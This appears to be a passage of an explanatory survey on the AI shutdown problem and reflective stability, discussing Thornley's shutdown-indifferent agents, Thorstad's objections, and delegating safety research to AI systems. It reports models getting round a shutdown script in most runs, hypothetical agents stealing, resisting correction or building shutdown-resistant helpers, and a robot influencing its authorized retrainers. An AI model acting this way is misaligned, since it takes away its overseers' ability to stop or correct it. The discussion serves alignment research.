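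The agent can also work towards distant aims. If it can earn its owner $1 today or $3 tomorrow, the larger gain tomorrow can outweigh the $1 forgone if shutdown comes first. It will avoid ordinary accidents too, because Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A car that crushes a robot doesn't send that signal, so the robot still has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic.

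#### The cost in performance

Thornley acknowledges that such agents can be reckless. In one of his examples, an agent can work honestly for $1 or steal $2. If nobody shuts it down afterwards, it will earn another $100. Honest work carries a 1% chance of shutdown and theft a 99% chance, so honesty yields $100 on average and theft $3. The agent steals anyway, because it gets $2 instead of $1 if it is shut down and $102 instead of $101 if it isn't. Thornley replies that the agent's owner can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good reply if the first theft does little damage.

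Thorstad's main objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is this loss of performance. He compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they would be better off not having paid, whether or not they end up in jail. This person overlooks that people who don't pay are more likely to go to jail.

He applies the objection to an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in small simulated grids. Pressing a button made a run longer. The training rewarded agents for varying the length of their runs and for collecting as many coins as they could in the time available. Cullen and colleagues measured the second quality as follows:

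$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_{l} P(l)\, \frac{\text{coins the agent expects in a run of length } l}{\text{most coins any agent could expect in that length}}$$

Here P(l) is the probability that the agent's behaviour produces a run of length l. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures. But suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run a hundred. An agent that presses the button half the time collects 50.5 coins on average and one that always presses it collects 100, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. The loss has no upper limit, because the first agent would still press only half the time if a long run offered a million coins. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

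The objection is strongest when an agent has to work to keep itself running. The owner of a warehouse robot can leave it switched on, so the robot's indifference to being shut down may do little harm. An agent running a business for months would need to keep its customers and regulators from having it shut down, and indifference could make it very bad at that.

#### Whether the preferences would last

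Incomplete preferences might give the agent a reason to change itself. Suppose it has no preference between 10 boxes with shutdown at noon and 30 boxes with shutdown at six, or between those 30 boxes and 9 boxes with shutdown at noon. It could then swap the 10 boxes for the 30, swap the 30 for the 9, and end up one box worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can plan ahead and refuse the last swap. This removes one reason for the agent to abandon its preferences, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to insist on the same preferences in a successor.

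Thornley accepts that an agent might build helpers that resist shutdown. But he expects it mostly to copy itself, because copying is easy and producing a capable helper with different preferences would probably take a training process that people could notice. This protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the training of other systems, because such a process would no longer look unusual.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* raises the concern that the training in an earlier version of Thornley's approach would have to generalize very robustly. Success in small grids is little evidence that it would.

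### How likely agents are to resist

If capable agents would accept shutdown anyway, there is less reason to take on the drawbacks of a special design. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that agents would resist shutdown in the cases that matter most, where carrying on would lead to catastrophe. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on may do harm. Suppose the warehouse robot values an injury to a worker at −500 boxes and expects to sort 10 boxes this morning. If it puts the chance of an injury at 1%, carrying on is worth 10 − 5 = 5 boxes. If its owner then shouts at it to stop and it raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth 10 − 25 = −15 boxes, so it stops willingly.

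This works only if the robot cares about injuries roughly as much as its owner does. Soares and colleagues describe a system that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still care enough about them to heed a desperate warning. He compares such an agent to a dog that drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

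In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

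A team at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting shutdown when the team explained how to comply. The models may therefore have been trying to finish their task, not to survive. Thorstad also points out that the study used one harmless task. It gives little support to the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, but it also can't show that they would comply. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study's most useful result for a designer is that a system can ignore a shutdown notice merely because it has a task to finish.

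### Delegating safety research

Some researchers hope AI systems will do much of the work of making later ones safe. The earlier systems would have to be general enough to do research, and would run on real computers. Researchers disagree about whether these systems must also be reflectively stable.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that nothing in a highly capable mind lasts unless something makes it last. Such a mind needs a source of new knowledge, and he thinks that gaining new knowledge on this scale involves changing parts of the mind that looked fundamental. The mind's strong pursuit of its goals then acts on everything in it, including its methods and concepts. A designer who wants the property "does not kill everyone" to survive therefore has to know what would keep it in place.

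Benson-Tilsen doesn't think a fixed architecture settles the matter, because the part a designer can write down may not be what really drives a highly capable mind, even if, as in a program that reasons by Bayes' rule, that part stays the same while beliefs change. In the discussion, one participant doubted that even an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Another found the steps about deep change, which the argument depends on, too unclear to assess. People have learned quantum mechanics without giving up their attachment to their children, so learning a great deal need not change all of a person's values, though no person has had the power to rewrite their own mind.

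Larsen has a similar worry about AI systems that would speed up safety research more than a hundredfold. They would have to be intelligent enough to do the work while staying absorbed in it, and he expects disaster if they began to reflect on their goals and think about the big picture. That makes safety research particularly hard to delegate.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* observes that problems of reflective stability are not obvious in the language models of its time. Developers trained those models with human feedback and got useful work from them without trying to make their values survive reflection. The paper's measurements don't settle whether this will continue, because they cover preferences in a card game, not a commitment to safe behaviour. A commenter on *Why Reflective Stability is Important* complains that people who work on making current methods safe generally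 overlook reflective stability.

Many of them may assume that people will stay in charge of any change to the system's goals. This is a coherent plan, but it relies on corrigibility, so the forklift problem applies to it. Its success also depends on how long the system works and how much harm it could do before anyone noticed a change. If an AI system doing research had a 0.1% chance each day of reasoning its way out of its goal, it would have a 99.3% chance of keeping the goal for a week and a 69% chance of keeping it for a year. Its developer could restore a saved copy every night, which would undo a harmless lapse but not one in which the system had already copied itself elsewhere. If a thousand copies were running, about one would be expected to lapse each day.

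#### Two intermediate proposals

One participant in a forum discussion of tiling results suggests a learning algorithm whose top level never changes. Everything below that level could improve without limit, so the system might become very powerful, but researchers would only have to prove things about the fixed top level. In the warehouse example, the engineer's search program would stay the same while adjusting the robot's thousand numbers.

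A commenter in the same discussion warns that the numbers might come to contain an agent with its own opinions about self-improvement. Knowing where the learning would eventually settle wouldn't rule this out, because any interesting system would take too long to get there. The proposer answers that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would also cover any agents inside it. Nobody has such a guarantee, and in the warehouse the robot can open the cabinet that holds the fixed program. The design would still help if it gave people a part of the system they could understand and guard.

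The other proposal, from a commenter on Larsen's note, is to warn an AI system about changes that would alter its values, so that it avoids them. The warnings might cover disconnecting itself from its reward signal, or gaining power or intelligence too quickly, and the system could practise avoiding these situations during training.

But a robot that had learned to avoid every change to its values would also avoid its owner, because retraining changes its values too. Its designer would have to teach it to accept changes from authorized people and avoid all others, and a capable robot might then find it easier to influence the authorized people than to avoid them.
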